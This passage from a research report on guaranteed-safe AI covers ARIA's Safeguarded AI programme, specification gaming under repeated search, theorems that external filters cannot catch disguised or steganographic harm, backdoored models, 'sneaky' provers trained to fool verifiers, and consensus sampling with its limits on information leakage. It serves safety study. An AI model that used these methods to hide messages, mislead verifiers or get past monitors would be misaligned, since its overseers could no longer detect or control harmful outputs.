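The proponents' case is strongest in narrow domains. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where conservative assumptions like the one about pedestrians are easy to state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach, but a critic in the post's discussion asks how anyone could write a conservative model of human psychology, and what share of valuable work the narrow domains cover.

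A conservative model must be broad enough to include what really happens and narrow enough that some useful action is provably safe. For the delivery robot, assuming a maximum speed for pedestrians does both. For a chatbot, a model in which readers might do anything after reading any text would include every real reader, but no text would pass the check. Gates that can't distinguish safe from dangerous situations face the same trade-off. Another commenter calls it "risible" to claim that useful conservative models are feasible, while someone replying defends the part of the plan that concerns software security.

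### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of these ideas described in this report. The programme, launched by Dalrymple, has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its original plan, published in early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

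The programme has since dropped its plan to fund specialised machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. In the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from that research to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

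ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. It is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

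The new focus suits the method, because a computer is much easier to model than a patient or an economy. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, without conceding that the critics were right. But the change means the programme will produce less evidence on whether world models can work outside computing. Ammann still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as later goals. She also expects that as AI agents take over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

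### What search does to a loose specification

A gap in a specification matters more when the generator makes many attempts, because programs that exploit the gap are often easier to prove correct. Suppose a model writes a real sorting routine 98% of the time and the empty-list program 2% of the time, and the specification requires only ascending order. The model can prove 1% of its real routines correct, but it can always do so for the empty-list program. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 98 real routines and 200 empty-list programs, so about two thirds of the accepted programs are useless.

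More attempts don't change the share of accepted programs that are useless, but a better prover lowers it. If the model could prove half of its real routines correct, the share would be only 4%. Training on the verifier's verdicts is riskier, because useless programs and real routines earn the same reward, and the model can earn it far more reliably with programs that return an empty list.

Wang, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their VeriGen-C experiments when the model wrote its own contracts. They compared three versions of their system on the same 435 tasks.

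| Version | Verified programs | Rejected as not matching the request |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 65 | 12 (18%) |
| Separate steps, with repairs after failed proofs | 183 | 80 (44%) |
| The same, with guidance on writing provable code and contracts | 298 | 51 (17%) |

Repair without guidance nearly tripled the number of verified programs, but the share with unsuitable contracts more than doubled. Dividing the work into steps may explain part of the rise. The researchers warn that repeated repair can make a failing proof succeed by weakening the contract until it no longer describes the intended behaviour. Guidance kept the share of unsuitable contracts down in their system, and a locked specification would prevent this weakening completely.

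Search can still exploit whatever a locked specification leaves out, as the slow programs in Breen and colleagues' tests suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that a measurable stand-in for harm may track people's judgements well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, so a stronger system needs a more accurate specification.

The amount of human review also grows as a system generates more, and how fast it grows depends on the kind of property being checked. In the project on 123 software libraries, people could read one short requirement, that a program exits normally, and apply it to all 239 test programs. A requirement about what a program should compute is usually specific to that program, so if a system writes a thousand different programs, people have a thousand specifications to read.

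## Are there harms that no inspection of outputs can catch?

Some rules can be stated precisely but can't be enforced by inspecting outputs alone, such as a rule that pictures must not contain secret messages. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of an AI-generated picture of a horse that secretly encodes a credit card number. An accomplice with the right key can read the number, but to everyone else it's an ordinary picture. Hiding messages this way is called steganography, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a generator can do it so well that no practical test of the picture alone reveals the message.

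### What the filtering theorems prove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* whether external filters could make an untrusted language model safe. They considered one filter that checks the user's prompt before the model sees it and another that checks the model's answer.

Ball and colleagues study prompt filters that must run much faster than the language model they protect and let innocent prompts through. Such a filter can query the model while developers are training the filter, but it can't see the model's internals in use. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of disguised harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. The model gives harmful answers to the disguised prompts and behaves normally on almost all others.

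The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors in parallel. If a puzzle takes a minute to solve and the filter has one second, the model can uncover a request hidden behind the puzzle but the filter can't. A filter that passes 99% of innocent prompts will therefore pass about 99% of the disguised ones. As with the robot's glass door, the distinguishability is close to zero for any filter that fast.

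A filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle too. But if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that the attacker uses, the filter fails even when it has more time than the model. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions but require a model that cooperates with malicious users.

Missing a harmful prompt matters less if a later check catches the answer. But Ball and colleagues show that for any language model with sufficiently varied answers, there is a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, as long as it can't break the cryptography.

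This proof depends heavily on its definition of harm. An answer counts as harmful because it hides something that would take longer to uncover than any practical filter could run. The definition represents how the world would respond to the answer, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge, but they worry about cases such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem doesn't show that this plan, or any other particular harm, is undetectable. Steganography fits the proof more closely, because the accomplice has a key that the filter lacks.

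The proof's assumptions are widely believed but unproven. Its time-lock puzzles depend on a calculation with products of two large primes, and a quantum computer could solve these puzzles quickly. Cryptographers have built puzzles that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof about prompts works with those puzzles.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems cover only filters that pass most innocent text, so a verifier can fall outside them by rejecting most candidates, as proof-carrying code does when it refuses every program with a loop. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if a model can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on loops but not for a ban on programs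 that run forever. The result doesn't show how often imperfect guards fail.

The theorems also assume that the text varies enough to carry a hidden message. A system that can answer only "yes" or "no" can leak at most one bit per answer.

The filters in the theorems get no help from the generator, but a verifier can require it to supply a certificate. However, the certificate can carry a hidden message. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the pair −1 and 3 proves it, since −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The pair 4 and −11 works equally well, as do infinitely many others, so a generator could encode a message in its choice of pair. The verifier can block the message by checking the certificate and then releasing only the 6.

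The theorems don't rule out methods that examine the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained their self-proving model, a small transformer, in several ways and measured how often it could justify the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 with a valid pair of integers.

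| Training method | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After the simplest proof training, a system that released only proven answers would abstain on about 40% of questions, although the model's answers were nearly always correct. Training the model on some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm removed most of these abstentions. Reinforcement learning also helped, but it was slow, and it requires a model that can already prove some of its answers.

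The verifier's soundness holds even if the generator has unlimited computing power and full access to the verifier's design, but it requires a mathematical definition of the right answer. Amit and colleagues also had to design the verifier by hand, and their methods require a separate model for each task. Interactive proofs exist for a wide range of mathematical problems, but nobody can write one for "this business plan is fair" without first defining fairness.

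### Learned verifiers and sneaky provers

When nobody can write down a sound verifier, developers can try to train one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems:

1. A small language model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones on problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, trains in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
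3. A fresh verifier trains on solutions from the earlier rounds as well, and the process repeats.

Over five rounds, the verifiers became harder for newly trained sneaky provers to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing budget. Verifiers with a thousandth of that budget remained vulnerable to some attacks until the last round. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a similar model can predict its mistakes more easily.

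As training progressed, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution also became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The study of sneaky solutions had design flaws, however. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

Training the prover only to get right answers eventually made its solutions almost unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable but were less accurate, and researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding it by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so they are easy to check.

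These verifiers aren't sound in the sense that Amit and colleagues' verifier is. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete, so a stronger prover might still find a convincing wrong solution.

### Consensus sampling

Inspecting a picture can't reveal a well-hidden message, but comparing the probabilities that several models give the picture may do so. A model that chose a picture to encode a particular number gives that picture a much higher probability than ordinary models would. Kalai and colleagues use this idea in consensus sampling. The system has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It handles each request as follows:

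1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
3. It takes the average of the s lowest probabilities and divides it by the average of all k.
4. It releases the output with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise it returns to the first step, and it abstains after R rejections.

Suppose each of three models can answer A, B or C, and only C is harmful. Two of the models are safe, so s is 2, although each of those two gives C 1% of the time.

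| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Unsafe model | Average of all three | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| B | 39% | 49% | 0% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 66% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 90% | 30.7% | 1% | 3.3% |

A model picked at random would give C 31% of the time. In one round of consensus sampling, the chance of drawing C and accepting it is 30.7% × 3.3%, or 1%.

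In general, the average of all k probabilities cancels out, so the chance that a round releases a given output is the average of its s lowest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over the s safest models. Adding this up over all harmful outputs and R rounds gives

chance of a harmful release ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

This limit resembles the N × h limit on best-of-N, except that h is now the risk of the safest models instead of the risk of an untrusted one. It holds for any definition of harm, and it covers harms that nobody has thought of or can detect.

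To find the abstention rate, let Z be the sum of the "two lowest" column, or in general the sum over all outputs of the average of the s lowest probabilities. Each round accepts something with probability Z, so

chance of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R.

In the example, Z is 50.5%. With one round, the system abstains 49.5% of the time and releases C 1% of the time. With five rounds, it abstains 3% of the time and releases C 1.9% of the time, below the 5% limit. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves a better trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

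The system has to calculate the probabilities itself by running each model. Suppose the unsafe model always output C but could report its probability of doing so as 0. The two lowest probabilities for C would then average 0.5% and all three would average 0.67%, so the system would accept C 75% of the time.

### How often do safe models agree?

Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. We measure the overlap of two models by taking the lower of their two probabilities for each output and adding these up. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 20%, the system abstains at most 0.9^R of the time after R rounds, or about 12% for 20 rounds.

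Models overlap much less on long texts. Suppose two safe models each choose evenly between two words at every position, and they share only one of those words. In a ten-word text, their overlap is one in 1,024. The system could compensate by allowing thousands of rounds, but the limit on harm rises in proportion to the number of rounds. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas.

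One test of consensus sampling used pictures generated for 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same model to hide a fictitious card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released no such pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe releases could still be as high as 12%.

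The test was also easy. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Separately developed models would overlap less. The unsafe source assigned its own picture a probability of 100%, which made that picture easy to spot.

An unsafe model can still leak information slowly. At most, it can choose which of R samples from the safe models the system releases, or make the system abstain. That gives it R + 1 options, so it can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per request. With R = 3, the limit is 2 bits, and leaking a 67-bit card number would take at least 34 requests.

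Consensus sampling gives little protection when models fail together. Some prompts that bypass one model's safety training work on many others, and if every model responds harmfully, consensus sampling will too. It should work better against a backdoor that an attacker has planted in one model. Developers also need evidence that s of their models are safe. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent failures, as Kohli found with nine judges.

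### A version that never abstains

*Reliable Consensus Sampling* is an algorithm that always releases something. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces it as a remedy for frequent abstention. After R rejections, it looks at the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and releases one of them, favouring those to which some models gave a high probability. The limit on risk becomes

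R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that an output chosen this way is harmful.

The paper treats the added term as negligible, but the term is small only if the original method would rarely have abstained. In the paper's tests, the original method abstained on 72% of requests when safe models were in the majority.

| Result of a request | Original | Version without abstention |
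|---|---|---|
| Output from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Output from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No output | 71.8% | 0% |

The new version released outputs from unsafe models more than twice as often as the earlier one, but these outputs made up a smaller share of everything it released, 17% compared with 28%. Neither figure directly measures harm, because an unsafe model can give a harmless answer.

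The new version can release harmful text more often than picking a model at random would. Suppose two safe models write varied texts that never match, while an unsafe model always writes the same harmful text. With R = 2, the original always abstains. The new version releases the harmful text whenever it has drawn it at least once, which happens 56% of the time. Picking a model at random would release it 33% of the time.

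### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They use this to criticise Bengio and colleagues' proposal to use trustworthy AI systems, which pursue no goals of their own, as guards for more dangerous ones. They ask why we shouldn't use the guard to do the work if it has to be as capable as the system it oversees.

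That objection applies to open-ended text, but not to tasks where checking is much easier than generating. Lean's kernel can check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that it could never have generated. The theorems about filters concern the harder task of recognising harm in varied text, without a certificate, while letting most innocent text through. They show that a fast filter can't make every untrusted chatbot safe. They don't affect a verifier that is sound for a stated property, because a proof would still be valid if Claude had hidden a message in the names of its intermediate theorems.

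Anyone with the key would still receive the message. Designers can reduce this risk by restricting what the system releases. If a question has one right answer and the system releases it in a fixed format, a generator can leak information only by choosing whether to answer. Safe models are also more likely to agree on such an answer, so consensus sampling would abstain less often. A system that must write long, varied texts gets neither benefit, and its developers still need evidence about the generators themselves.
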